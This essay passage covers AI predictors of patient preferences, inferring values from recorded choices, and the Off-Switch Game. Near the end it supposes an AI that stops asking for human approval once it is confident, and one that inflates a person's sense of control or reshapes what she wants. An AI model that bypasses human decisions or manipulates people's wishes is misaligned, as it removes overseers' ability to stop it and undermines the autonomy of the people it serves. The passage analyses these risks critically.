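Suppose a patient was so afraid of needles that she would have refused an injection she needed. Earp and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, agree with the philosopher Ben Schwan that a predictor should look for the treatment that fits her deeper values and ignore the phobia. That may be kinder, but it abandons premise 1. The aim is no longer to pick what she would have picked, and somebody has to judge which of her motives count.

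No one can check whether an AI correctly predicted what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues point out that the patient may never recover, and that a patient who does may have changed. Researchers can only test predictors on people who can still answer, and hope that the results apply to incapacitated patients too.

#### Who should decide about the predictor?

In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a patient preference predictor. But a major theme was that surrogates should decide how to make the treatment decision. They seemed to want the predictor's help while keeping the right to decide.

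Patients could also help make their own predictor. Sim and colleagues had 15 people train an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them in five imagined situations. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, though they had entered their preferences beforehand and the sample was tiny. Some imagined the agent as an adviser, others as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. Patients who trained an agent and decided its powers would shape at least part of its later advice or decisions, which is closer to authorship than a prediction from data they never knew anyone would use.

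### What a record of chosen items leaves out

Many AI systems learn people's preferences from their choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as a game between a person and an AI assistant. The assistant receives a set of the person's choices, estimates how much the person values each option, and tries to get the person as much value as possible. How well this works depends on what the data record.

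Suppose an assistant watches Sen's polite fruit-eater take an apple from a basket with one mango and two apples, and concludes that he prefers apples. The next day it hands out the fruit from a similar basket and gives him an apple, although he was hoping for the mango. The assistant matched the choice he would have made but got his preference wrong, because he turns down the last mango only when he is choosing for himself. More records of his own choices from such baskets would make the assistant more confident in the mistake. To avoid it, the assistant would have to record who chose and what else was in the basket, and then find out how he feels when someone else hands him the mango.

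An assistant can also go wrong when it knows a person's taste in items perfectly but ignores the value they place on choosing. Suppose a gardener would plan a flower bed worth 70 points to her, and planning it herself is worth another 15, for a total of 85. An AI would plan a bed worth 80, but she would have no part in choosing it. If the AI draws up a shortlist and she picks from it, the bed is worth 78 and her part in choosing it is worth 12, for a total of 90.

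| Who chooses the plants | Flower bed | Choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| The AI | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The gardener, from the AI's shortlist | 78 | 12 | 90 |

Taking over makes her 5 points worse off, but an AI that counts only the flower bed expects it to make her 10 points better off. The AI also overlooks the best arrangement, because it ranks a bed worth 78 below one worth 80.

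If she turns down the AI's plan, the AI may wrongly conclude that she values its flower bed at less than 70, or that she refused by mistake. If it also recorded who chose each plan, it could learn that she accepts its plans only when they are worth more than 85.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. In a study with 24 people, more automation improved performance but weakened their sense of control. The researchers found that people could keep that sense while performing almost as well as possible, much as the gardener does with her shortlist.

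*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI developers more broadly for treating data about preferences as an adequate substitute for people's values. The gardener's case supports criticism of the data more than criticism of preferences themselves, because she clearly prefers to plan her own flower bed, but a list of plants doesn't show that preference.

The omission matters more as AI gets better at prediction. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* discusses the Off-Switch Game, a well-known model in which an AI can act at once or let a person decide whether it should go ahead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI asks and she stops it whenever the action is bad for her, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the AI has a good reason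 to ask.

Now suppose the AI becomes certain that the action is worth 10. Acting and asking are then both worth 10, and even a slight delay makes asking worse. An AI that values only results will stop asking once it can predict her well enough. But if deciding for herself is worth another 2 points to her, asking is worth 12, and the AI has a reason to ask even when it already knows the answer.

Adding those 2 points isn't enough if the AI measures them by how much in control the gardener feels, because it could then earn them by letting her believe that she chose. It could also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* points out that an AI judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences gets the same score whether it respected people's agency or shaped their wishes. After the gardener has followed the AI's suggestions for a year, her own choices may partly reflect what it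 taught her to like. The AI's records would therefore have to include what it showed her, what it left out, and whether she could have chosen something else.
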